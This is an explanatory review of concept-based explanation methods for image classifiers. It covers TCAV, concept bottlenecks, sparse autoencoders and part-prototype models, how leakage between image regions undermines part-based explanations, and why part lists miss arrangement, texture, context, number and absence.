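# Explaining vision models beyond object parts: relations, texture, scene context, number and absence

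## How concept explanations work and what a list of parts cannot express

Concept-based explanation methods in explainable AI describe an image classifier's behaviour in words people already use, such as "beak", "wheel" or "striped". Most date from 2017 or later, and they grew partly out of dissatisfaction with heatmaps, which mark the important pixels but leave the viewer to work out why they matter. Many concept explanations are lists of object parts. For example, an explanation might say that the model classified an image as a bicycle because of the wheels and the handlebar. But a classifier could also be using the arrangement of the parts, the texture of a surface, the scene around the object, the number of wheels, or the absence of a feature.

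### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A classifier turns that grid into one score for each class on a fixed list, and its answer is the class with the highest score. It computes the scores in layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers, called activations, from the activations of the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights in these computations until the scores fit the labels on a large collection of photographs.

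Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the older design, slide small filters across the image. Each filter, or unit, produces a map of how strongly its pattern matches at each position, and the next layer runs its own filters over those maps. The final layers combine the maps into class scores. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) examined AlexNet, an early CNN, layer by layer. They found that colour and texture units dominated the first two layers, while more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth.

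*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which starts by cutting the image into square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, its patch token, and the model adds a learned vector for the patch's position. The model also includes one extra vector, the class token, in the sequence. The sequence then passes through alternating blocks of attention and small feed-forward networks. In attention, each token takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. A token for a patch of sky can therefore hold information about the bird below it after a single layer. At the end, a classification head computes the class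 scores from only the class token.

CNNs have two-dimensional neighbourhoods built into every layer, whereas a vision transformer has to learn all spatial relations between patches from data. This matters for explanation because nearly all methods for locating a concept within an image assume that an activation at some position describes that position. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) points out that vision transformers break this assumption.

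### What a concept adds to a heatmap

The simplest heatmap shows, for each pixel, how fast the class score would change if the pixel changed. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how much people learn from such maps. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption across the bottom. The caption always matched the class in one training set and was wrong at different rates in the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out roughly whether each one relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They picked the right one 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The test was small and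 used two kinds of heatmap, but heatmaps are plainly hard to interpret when a bright area over a cab could mean that the colour, the outline or the wheels mattered.

A concept is a human-understandable property, such as "beak" or "striped", matched to a unit, a direction or a region in the model's activations. Researchers have not agreed on a sharper definition. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) offers no precise definition and instead requires that examples of a concept be meaningful on their own, look alike, and matter for the correct prediction. Lee and colleagues by default count any notion that natural language can describe as a concept. This includes "left of" and "three wheels", though current methods rarely use such concepts. A presence score is a number for how strongly a concept is detected in an image. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) treats it as the output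 of a detector that maps an image to a probability between 0 and 1. A part vocabulary is a set of concepts that all name object parts.

### Four ways to find concepts in a model

Network Dissection starts from human labels. Bau and colleagues assembled a dataset, Broden, in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, and which also has labels for colours, textures and scenes. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, scaled its map up to the size of the image, and kept the region above that level. Writing $M_k(x)$ for this region and $L_c(x)$ for the labelled mask of concept $c$, the score is intersection over union across the whole dataset:

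$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector when its overlap score for some concept passes 0.04, which is a low threshold. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.3, that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, and that overlap doesn't establish whether the network uses the unit to represent the concept. The alignment between concepts and single units is loose, but a good control experiment by Bau and colleagues shows that it is real. They rotated the 256 axes of AlexNet's fifth layer at random, which loses no information and leaves the classifier just as accurate, and the number of distinct concepts matched to a unit fell by 80%.

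The method can find only concepts that the labels contain, as its inventors say. When they merged their sources to build Broden, they dropped positional words, so "left front cat leg" became "cat" and "leg". The method therefore could not identify a unit as a detector of left legs, even if the network had one.

Kim and colleagues replaced single units with directions. To test "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs both sets through the network up to layer $l$, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. Such a classifier is a probe: a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test what can be read from them. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, $v_C^l$, is the concept activation vector. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ on image $x$ is then

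$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the vector of activations at layer $l$ and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the score for class $k$. In words, it is the rate at which the score for "zebra" rises as the activations move slightly in the "striped" direction. The method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), reports the fraction of the class's images for which this number is positive. Values near 1, 0.5 and 0 indicate a mostly positive, neutral or negative influence, according to *α-TCAV* (2026).

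Random photographs also yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues refit each concept's direction, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. For zebras, this test removed "dotted", which had scored high in one layer, and left "striped" with the highest score. However, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that a common method of fitting directions can produce arbitrary TCAV scores, and *Explaining Explainability* (2024) showed that directions can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with one another, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

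A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts in from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train one function $g$ to map the image to a list of concept values and a second function $f$ to map those values to the answer. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, so it depends on the image only through the list. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour, their best bottleneck model had an error of 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, it did slightly better than the ordinary network.

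The design makes it easy to intervene, which means deliberately changing the image or the activations to see whether the output changes. On the x-rays, replacing just two predicted concepts with a radiologist's values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Probes on an ordinary network offer no comparable way to intervene. They were also less accurate in the bird experiment, getting 9% of the attributes wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues stress that even an accurate probe does not show whether the network uses the concept the probe detects.

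Sparse autoencoders need no labels. At the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, argued that the single neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. They instead used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, applied one to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. With the activations as the rows of a matrix $A$, they sought a dictionary $D$ and non-negative codes $Z$ that make $\|A - ZD\|^2$ small, with at most eight non-zero codes per token. Each token has 768 numbers, and the dictionary has 32,000 entries and recovers over 88% of the variance. Someone still has to look at the images that activate an entry and name it.

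Recent work has reopened the question of whether neurons make poor features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as those of autoencoders, though this result is for text. Images seem to be harder for autoencoders. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) measured how consistently each feature keeps to one meaning and reported scores of 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language at the same layer. It attributes the low vision score partly to treating image patches independently, which ignores how neighbouring patches are related. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) also distinguishes features that carry information about one spot from those that carry information about the whole image.

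### Images with the same part scores

Once there are presence scores, the usual next step is to relate them to the output. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) observed that most methods stop at a list of concepts with their importance, and instead fitted a function from concepts to outputs. This is a surrogate model: a simpler, readable model fitted to reproduce another model's outputs. A small one appears in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022). Each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score for "golf course" is

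$$2.61\,\text{grass} - 1.94\,\text{building} + 1.85\,\text{sky} - 1.75\,\text{wall} + 1.03\,\text{person} - 0.87\,\text{road} + 3.71$$

A photograph with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78. The formula for "street" gives 5.83, so the surrogate answers "street". If the person moves from the pavement to the roof, neither number changes.

Let $c(x)$ be the vector of part presence scores for image $x$, and suppose that an explanation is any function of that vector, such as a weighted sum, a decision tree or a ranked list. If $c(x_1) = c(x_2)$, the explanation is the same for both images. If the model's outputs differ, no such explanation can account for both, because the outputs depend on something the part scores leave out. For example, suppose the model gives "bicycle" 0.9 on one image and 0.3 on the other. Any surrogate that predicts the output from $c(x)$ must return a single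 value $v$ for the two. Since $|0.9 - v| + |0.3 - v| \geq 0.6$, it is off by at least 0.3 on at least one of them.

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, put the same idea in statistical terms and base a completeness score on it. The scores of a sufficient set of concepts should contain everything needed to recover the model's output. In their example, a model outputs whether an odd number of its $m$ independent yes-or-no features are on. The explanation is perfect when all $m$ features are used as concepts, but no better than guessing if any one is left out.

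The five image pairs below are invented, and nobody has run a model on them. In each pair, both images have the same list of parts under a plausible part vocabulary.

| The two images | Part entries in common | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| An assembled bicycle; the same bicycle in pieces on a garage floor | wheel, frame, saddle, handlebar | arrangement |
| A plain white pony; a zebra in the same pose | head, mane, leg, hoof, tail | surface texture |
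| A canoe on a river; the same canoe on a car park's tarmac | hull, bow, seat | background |
| A bicycle; a tricycle | wheel, frame, saddle, handlebar, pedal | number of instances |
| A mug; a small jug with a spout | handle, rim, base | a rival class's feature, "spout", missing from the vocabulary |

The last pair is the easiest to overlook, because the explanation of the mug looks complete. A classifier may well lower its score for "mug" when it detects a spout, in which case part of the reason for answering "mug" is that there is no spout, and a list of the parts present has no place for it. (A neuron whose activation falls when a concept is added is a related case, encoded absence.)

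Some gaps can be filled by adding one entry to the list, such as "spout" or "striped", though with "striped" the list no longer contains only parts. Describing how parts are arranged takes many more entries. With 20 parts and four spatial relations, there are $20 \times 19 \times 4 = 1{,}520$ statements of the form "the saddle is above the pedal", and more if two wheels are treated as separate parts.

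The argument holds only at the precision at which the concept names mean something to a reader. Real presence scores are decimals that almost never match exactly between two photographs, so a flexible surrogate could distinguish the bicycle from the tricycle by the fourth decimal place of "wheel". It would fit the outputs, but a person who read "wheel: high" would still not know why they differed. This is one form of concept leakage, in which exact values carry information beyond what the names convey to a reader. The argument also does not identify the missing ingredient, since the canoe's score might drop because of the tarmac or because of a shadow on the hull. It applies only partly to TCAV, because the gradient in TCAV's formula depends on all the activations and can differ between images with identical part scores, although the result is still a number attached to the word "wheel".

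### What a model encodes and what an explanation can express

An explanation that mentions only parts does not show that the model uses only parts. The explanation can express only what its designer's choice of vocabulary and grammar allows, and the model's activations may encode other information.

*Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) shows the second kind of limit in isolation, with an experiment in which the concept values contain the necessary information but the format cannot use it. The task is to decide whether each disc in an image of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle is correctly placed, using concepts that describe which disc is larger and which lies directly on top of which. Standard bottlenecks, which handle one object at a time, scored between 51% and 55% on a measure where chance is 50%. In a separate test on deliberately corrupted images,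 correcting the concept values brought them to 60% at best, while relational versions, whose rules can refer to other discs, reached 100%. A flat list of every statement about every pair of discs reached 83% in the main experiment but failed when the tower had one more disc.

An explanation can also include a relation that the model does not use. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021) argues that explanations need the relations between parts as well as their occurrence, and fits logical rules containing spatial relations to a CNN's behaviour. Such a rule might require the eyes to be above the mouth. This is always true in ordinary photographs of faces, so the rule would also fit the outputs of a network that ignored their order. A faithful explanation describes what the model used, and fitting the outputs does not establish that. The same limitation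 applies to *AnyBottle* (2026), which picks autoencoder concepts by how much each reduces disagreement with the original model. It will reproduce the model's mistakes, as an explanation should, but it cannot find a concept that its dictionary lacks, even if the model depends on it.

A vocabulary that includes "three wheels" could express the correct explanation for the tricycle, but it would not show that the explanation is correct. A probe might recover the number of wheels from the activations even if the classifier is responding to the wide rear axle. A first test would be to paint out one rear wheel, leave the axle unchanged, and check whether the classifier's output changes.

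## Explanations built from object parts

A part-based explanation needs a set of part names and a way to find those parts in new images. Both often come from datasets in which people have outlined parts by hand, and their labeling rules limit what the explanation can include.

### How annotators divide objects into parts

PartImageNet, which several of the studies below use, has part outlines for about 24,000 images in 158 ImageNet classes, many of them animals. ImageNet, the standard dataset for image classification, has 1,000 classes, and *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the outlines to all of them. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the extended dataset, which has 100 images per class and 406,364 outlined parts.

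The difficulty was deciding what the parts are. For a hammer, Li and colleagues took handle, striker and hammerhead from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. Where Wikidata had no clear answer, they asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. Head, body, foot and tail were enough for most four-legged animals, but a ram also got a horn. A flatworm is so hard to divide that the whole animal counts as one part. Together, the outlines must cover the whole object. When two parts largely overlap, the annotators keep only the larger, so an acoustic guitar has a fingerboard but no strings. These rules are sensible for outlining, but they leave out properties that have no region of their own, such as a zebra's stripes or the order of the parts.

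The size of a part vocabulary depends on how parts are counted. Li and colleagues count about 3,300 part categories because they treat the heads of different animals as separate categories. *PARTONOMY* (Blume, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts 818 distinct part names in the same dataset. Its own set of about 1,000 images has 862 part names for 534 kinds of object, including specialised parts such as the spraying rig of an agricultural plane. The paper also tests how well models that handle both images and text can outline the parts. The outlines from one of these models, LISA-13B, overlapped with the human outlines by only 5.9% on average, so hand-made labels were still hard to replace in 2025.

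### From sufficient regions to rules

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) introduces GEPC, a system that uses a small number of labelled images to explain how a trained classifier behaves on a whole class.

It first divides each image into superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels. To label them, it finds the most similar image among those with part labels and matches the two using features from several layers of a CNN. A match counts for more when its displacement agrees with those of other matches. Each superpixel then takes the label at the point matched to its centre. On PartImageNet, this gave the right label 84.28% of the time, averaged over the 158 classes. Roughly one superpixel in six gets the wrong label, so a rule can name the wrong part even when the search has found the right region.

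The next step involves the classifier itself. Let $\pi_c(x)$ be its score for class $c$ on image $x$, and let $x_N$ be the image with everything blurred except the superpixels in a set $N$. The set is a minimal sufficient explanation if

$$\pi_c(x_N) > 0.9\,\pi_c(x)$$

and no smaller set within $N$ also passes. One photograph often has several such sets. A beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step, collects as many as it can find. GEPC then replaces the superpixels with their part names, so that a set might become {head, wing, beak}.

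Finally, a greedy algorithm condenses these sets into a short list for the class. It picks the part set that is sufficient in the most images, removes those images, and repeats with the rest. Suppose that in 100 photographs {head, beak} is sufficient in 50, {wing, tail} in 40 and {body} in 30. The 50 {head, beak} images include 30 of the {wing, tail} images and five of the {body} images. The algorithm picks {head, beak}, then {body}, which adds 25 images, and then {wing, tail}, which adds at most ten. Rathore and Tadepalli credit each held-out image to the first part set on the list that covers it, so a chart of the results could give {wing, tail} 10% even though it was sufficient in 40% of the photographs.

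The finished list has the logical form "(head and beak) or (body) or (wing and tail)". It cannot contain a negative condition such as "and no spout", because the search keeps regions and checks whether they are enough. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, separate an image's sufficient components from its necessary ones, and GEPC looks only for sufficient ones. If the head and the tail are each sufficient alone, a reader of the rules might think that the classifier needs the head, but the score could stay high after the head is removed.

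### Spatial rules and what coverage measures

Rathore and Tadepalli also tried rules made of spatial relations, such as "head above body", "head left of beak" and "head adjacent to wing". For a handful of classes from each dataset, lists of these rules covered a larger share of the bird and car images than lists of part rules did, but not a larger share of the ImageNet images. "Above" was the most prominent relation.

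A relational rule's higher coverage does not by itself show that the classifier uses the arrangement of parts. In an example from Rathore and Tadepalli, {head, body} covers 19% of the images and "head above body" covers 54%. The relational rule covers more because it can also match images whose sufficient set is {head, body, tail}, which the part rule does not match. Any image that satisfies "head above body" has a head and a body in its sufficient set, so a looser part rule, "the set includes a head and a body", would cover at least as many images without mentioning position.

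GEPC also cannot detect whether the classifier uses position, because it probes the classifier only by blurring, which leaves every remaining part in place. Like the rule that the eyes are above the mouth, "head above body" is true of most bird photographs whatever the classifier does. Testing whether position matters would require moving the head below the body without changing its appearance, then checking whether the score changes. CoReX, another method that puts spatial relations into its explanations, would need the same test. Rathore and Tadepalli make a more modest claim for their lists, which they say are not surrogate models because one explanation may fit several classes.

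"Background" is among the labels in their bird images, but they removed relations involving it on the grounds that these give no meaningful insight. This lowered coverage. For example, an image would drop out if its only sufficient set consisted of a wing and a patch of sky. Because the sets are minimal, the wing without the sky would have scored below the threshold. The images that dropped out are therefore probably ones where the surroundings contributed to the score, unless the supposed background was really a mislabelled part of the bird. A reader checking for reliance on the background would most want to see these images.

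### Classifiers that compare parts with prototypes

Instead of explaining a finished classifier, one can build a classifier that works by comparing parts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. A CNN turns the image into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. The model also learns ten prototypes per class, each a vector of the same length, and gives prototype $p_j$ the score

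$$g_j = \max_{z} \log \frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $z$ runs over the grid and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The score is high when at least one position in the grid has a vector close to the prototype. The class scores are weighted sums of these numbers. During training, each prototype moves to the nearest vector from a real training image of its class, so that people can look at the patch it stands for. On a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the one for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

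This is a list of presence scores in which pictures, instead of names, identify the parts. Because each score is a maximum, one good match gives the same score as three equally good ones, and the final sum does not record where the matches were. ProtoTree, a later model, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree whose branches test whether a part is present, so its explanations can at least include the absence of a part.

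Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models and found that a match between an image patch and a prototype does not show whether they are similar in shape, colour or texture. Some later models display several example patches for each prototype, which helps, but viewers must still guess what the patches have in common. LucidPPN adds colour to the explanation but leaves out shape and texture. Elhadri and colleagues also describe a bird photograph in which ProtoTree gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that a person may find quite unlike the prototypes.

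### Evidence from outside the part

Chen and colleagues stress that their network uses its explanations to classify, whereas other methods fit explanations afterwards. The similarity scores do feed into the answer, but "this part of the image looks like that" also implies that the score came from the pixels of that part. This is false when a vision transformer has attention leakage, meaning that information from the rest of the image reaches a region's tokens and the explanation credits it to that region. Attention leakage differs from concept leakage, since even a plain yes or no for "beak" would mislead if the evidence came from the wing.

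Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how much this happens between parts of the same object. They trained linear probes to predict attributes such as bill shape, first from the tokens on the correct part and then from the tokens on the other parts. Part specificity is the difference in accuracy between the two. With DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the difference on bird photographs was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, so probes predicted the head's attributes almost as well from the wing's tokens as from the head's own.

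That result alone would prove little, because birds with black heads may tend to have black wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test with attention between parts blocked in every layer, which prevents leakage but preserves real correlations between head and wing. The gap rose to 0.070 on birds, and on photographs of faces it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. They summarise the increase as about threefold for birds and tenfold for faces, but it varied widely between models, ranging on birds from 1.2 times for a model called MAE to 3.7 times for DINOv3. They suggest that the effect is clearer on faces because face attributes, such as wearing a hat and smiling, are less related to one another.

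They found a similar problem in a transformer built for chest x-rays. The region that best predicted a finding overlapped the radiologists' outline of it 53% of the time, and blocking attention between regions raised this to 62%. A model that detects a collapsed lung from the drain tube used to treat it would be of little use for patients who have not yet been treated.

### The isolation audit

In *Keeping Parts Honest* (November 2026), Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams asked how much the accuracy of part-based classifiers depends on leakage. In their isolation audit, they pass the patch tokens of each explained region through the transformer with no other patch tokens present, first with the original weights and then after retraining the last layers under the same restriction.

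They also measure leakage by altering pixels. Let $E_r(x)$ be the evidence that a classifier reports for region $r$ of image $x$, and let $x_{\text{only }r}$ be the image with every other explained region removed. The cross-part score is

$$\frac{\sum_r |E_r(x_{\text{only }r}) - E_r(x)|}{\sum_r |E_r(x)|}$$

which is zero if the evidence for each region comes from that region alone. Let $x_{\text{without }r}$ be the image with only region $r$ removed. The retained evidence is then $\sum_r |E_r(x_{\text{without }r})| \,/\, \sum_r |E_r(x)|$, and it should be close to zero, because a part that is no longer in the image should have little evidence to its name.

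The table gives results, in percent, on CUB-200, the standard dataset of 200 bird species. For the last two columns, Tomczyk and colleagues filled the removed regions with the average colour.

| Classifier | Accuracy as published | Regions encoded alone | Same, after retraining | Cross-part score | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 83.7 |
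| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 11.6 |

PDiscoFormer lost 33 points, ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer lost 40 and 48, and ProtoViT lost 82, which left it close to chance. (ProtoPNet ran on a transformer here instead of its original CNN.) SOP, which already encodes its groups of patches separately, lost only five points and improved with retraining. In Tomczyk and colleagues' illustrated examples, a part kept 75 to 95% of its original evidence in existing models after its pixels were removed. The last column gives the averages over 200 test images, which are a little lower for the four models that leak.

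The drop in accuracy may reflect unfamiliar input as well as leakage, because a transformer trained on whole images has never processed a beak by itself. Retraining helps to separate the two. PDiscoFormer regained all but four points, which suggests that its parts hold enough information but the original weights did not rely on it. ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer regained much less. ProtoViT's result depends partly on the small size of its regions, since it reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it their own, larger parts. Small regions may also explain its low cross-part score, because removing a few small patches leaves most of the bird in the picture.

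The retained evidence is harder to explain away. If a classifier retains four-fifths of its evidence for "head" after a flat patch of colour replaces the head, that evidence did not come mainly from the head. Retained evidence was also high when Tomczyk and colleagues used blur or random noise instead.

### A score that adds up over isolated parts

Tomczyk and colleagues then built IsoPartFormer, a classifier that rules out such leakage. It first separates the object from the background and crops the image to the object. A part-finding step, trained without part labels, then divides the object into the same six coarse parts for every image in a dataset. The transformer processes each part separately, and its output tokens for part $k$ are averaged into a vector $f_k$, the node for that part.

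Isolation also removes anything that two parts reveal only in combination. IsoPartFormer puts some of this back through edges. For each pair of parts $u$ and $v$, it joins their tokens from the transformer's earlier layers and runs them together through the last few, which gives a vector $f_{uv}$. Six parts make 15 pairs. Every class $c$ has a learned prototype for each node, $P_{ck}$, and for each edge, $Q_{c,uv}$, and its score is

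$$z_c = \sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big) + \sum_{(u,v)} \frac{s'}{|\mathcal{E}|}\big(\cos(f_{uv}, Q_{c,uv}) - 1\big)$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the object that part $k$ covers, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of edges, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned constants. Each term is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise. The explanation consists of these same terms, compared with those of the three next most likely classes, so nothing in the score is missing from it.

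The model reached 91.9% accuracy on CUB-200, compared with 92.6% for a version with full attention. Tomczyk and colleagues compared the two versions on three datasets and found that isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points. The edges added 0.8 points overall on CUB-200, and 2.9 points on the quarter of images where the parts alone left the most doubt between two species.

To test the explanations, Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from 200 images and compared the effect on the score with the contribution the explanation listed for each part. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. A high value is expected when the score is a sum of separately computed terms, but it still means that a reader can predict what removing a part will do. In another test, they replaced a part with the same part from a different species. The term for that part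 then pointed to the donor species in 57 to 80% of cases and to the original in at most 0.5%, while the terms for the other parts barely changed.

In a pilot study with 33 people, IsoPartFormer's explanations helped less than one might hope. Participants using them picked the right species out of four 43.4% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ordinary heatmap. They predicted the model's own answer 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% with ProtoViT. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer.

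The design also leaves out much of what a classifier might use. The model receives only the object, so it has no scene context. Tomczyk and colleagues think this may be part of why it trails the best leaky classifier on some datasets of general objects, where the sea or the sky helps to identify a ship or an aircraft. Edges join only pairs of parts, so the model has no separate term for a pattern that depends on three parts together. An absent part has zero weight for every class, so its absence cannot directly favour one class over another.

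The edges probably do not capture arrangement either. Before encoding a part, IsoPartFormer shifts the part's position labels so that it sits at the centre of the grid, and each edge starts from tokens that carry these shifted labels. Going by the published formulas, an edge can record that a head and a wing go together, but not which was higher in the image or how far apart they were, except for what can be inferred from their outlines.

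A region's contribution can depend on other regions even when the contributions add up exactly to the model's output. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, also cut regions out before encoding them and sum their contributions, and they can name the concepts in each region. But their model multiplies each region's evidence by an attention weight, and the weights must sum to one across the image, so removing one region changes the contributions of all the others.

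### Vocabularies learned without part labels

A vocabulary of six unnamed parts is small. Two models from 2026 learn much larger vocabularies from the activations of existing transformers. They are the strongest evidence so far that concepts tied to image regions can describe most of what such a transformer encodes.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) builds on DINOv2 without changing its weights. The model has a dictionary of 1,024 concepts and can use at most 16 per image. It assigns every location in the image to exactly one of these concepts, which divides the image into regions that don't overlap. For each concept, it also stores an attribute, a code for how the wheel in this image, for example, differs from a typical wheel. A small decoder must then reconstruct DINOv2's summary of the whole image using only the concepts, their locations and their attributes.

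A simple classifier trained on the reconstruction, which uses 16 concepts per image, scored 83.2% on ImageNet, against 83.4% for DINOv2 itself. Without the attributes, accuracy fell by 12.2 points, so a good share of the useful information is in how the parts look rather than which parts are present. However, the attributes are unnamed codes, so readers have to work out from examples whether one stands for a colour or a texture.

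People found DisParQ's concepts fairly easy to recognise. Pardyl and colleagues asked 120 participants which of four regions in a new image matched a given concept. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, compared with 60% for PIP-Net (an earlier prototype model) and 53% for CFM (the other model from 2026). Guessing would give 25%. Participants also rated DisParQ's concepts as significantly more consistent than the other two models'.

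DisParQ's explanation of a single prediction leaves out some of the information its decoder receives. The decoder gets a map with a concept and a position at every location, so it can use arrangement, size and number. The explanation is a short list of concepts, each with the drop in the class score when that concept is removed from the description. If the score depended on two wheels being side by side, the list would include "wheel" and its score drop, but not the arrangement.

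Leakage is a concern here too. DisParQ takes its concepts from DINOv2 tokens that have already exchanged information across the whole image, and Aniraj and colleagues found leakage between parts in models including DINOv2. Removing "wheel" from the description differs from removing the wheel from the photograph, because the tokens for the door may hold information about the wheel. Pardyl and colleagues caution that their concepts do not establish that a prediction is causally grounded.

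*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), first published in January, trains a sparse autoencoder on the patch tokens of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. It first smooths the tokens to make those of similar neighbouring patches more consistent. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of 8,192 concepts, of which about 12 on average are active per patch, and its training forces the earliest entries to be the most general. *CFM* then names each concept with the word whose text vector is closest to the concept's own vector.

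CFM also links concepts into a hierarchy. Let $S_j$ be the set of patches where concept $j$ is active, and let $a_j(p)$ be its strength at patch $p$. Concept $i$ becomes a parent of $j$ when

$$\frac{\sum_{p \in S_i \cap S_j} a_j(p)}{\sum_{p \in S_j} a_j(p)}$$

exceeds a threshold, which means that $i$ is nearly always active wherever $j$ is. By this rule "turtle" can be the parent of both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell", although one is a kind of turtle and the other is a part of one. These links hold across the whole dataset and do not describe how things are arranged in a particular picture. Wittenmayer and colleagues compare single patches precisely so that "field" does not become the parent of "cow". This keeps the hierarchy clean, but it also means that the hierarchy cannot express a link between an object and its usual surroundings, even if a classifier relies on one.

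A simple classifier trained on CFM's concepts scored 78.9% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one trained directly on CLIP. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, it scored 55.4%, compared with 55.1%. Wittenmayer and colleagues had five people rate each of about 1,000 concepts. The raters found more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of raters gave at least the middle score of "somewhat consistent". The concepts' names were far better than randomly drawn ones, but this is a weak baseline, and Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that naming still needs work.

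DisParQ and CFM are hard to rank from the published scores. One score, from 0 to 100, measures how reliably a concept covers the same human-labelled part across images. Pardyl and colleagues report 16.3 for DisParQ and 12.4 for CFM, while Wittenmayer and colleagues report 15.3 for CFM. Pardyl and colleagues kept only the 16 strongest CFM concepts in each image, which suits a model designed around that limit. All of these scores are low, partly because a learned concept need not follow the boundaries annotators drew. For example, a concept that consistently covered a guitar's strings would match no part outlined in PartImageNet++.

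## Adding spatial relations to an explanation

A relation is a property of two or more things together, such as "left of" or "larger than". Researchers have added relations to explanations in two ways. CoReX (2024) fits readable rules about positions to the outputs of a classifier that has already been trained, as GEPC does with its spatial rules. Relational concept bottleneck models (2023) are new classifiers that compute their answers from relations. IsoPartFormer's edges do this only in a limited way. Both approaches require someone to choose the relations, and studies of human vision suggest that "above" and "left of" are not enough.

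### The relations people use in small image fragments

Shimon Ullman's group at the Weizmann Institute used minimal images to study which relations people need to recognise an object. A minimal image is a patch of a photograph that people can recognise, but not once it is made slightly smaller or blurrier. Recognition drops abruptly, so comparing the two versions can show what mattered. In one pair, the unrecognisable version lacked the sharp corner where two contours met.

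*Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman, 2017) describes a program that tries to locate everything people can name in such a patch, about eight elements on average. It tries out combinations of points, contours and regions, and a classifier trained on annotated examples scores each combination by how its members are related. The basic version used only location, relative location and appearance. The extended version used 14 relations and properties, including whether two contours are parallel, whether one continues smoothly into the other, and whether a point lies inside a region. Four of the 14 describe a single element, such as how dark a point is. The basic version's output overlapped with human annotations by 0.48 on average, and the extended version's by 0.62. Different people's annotations agreed at 0.78.

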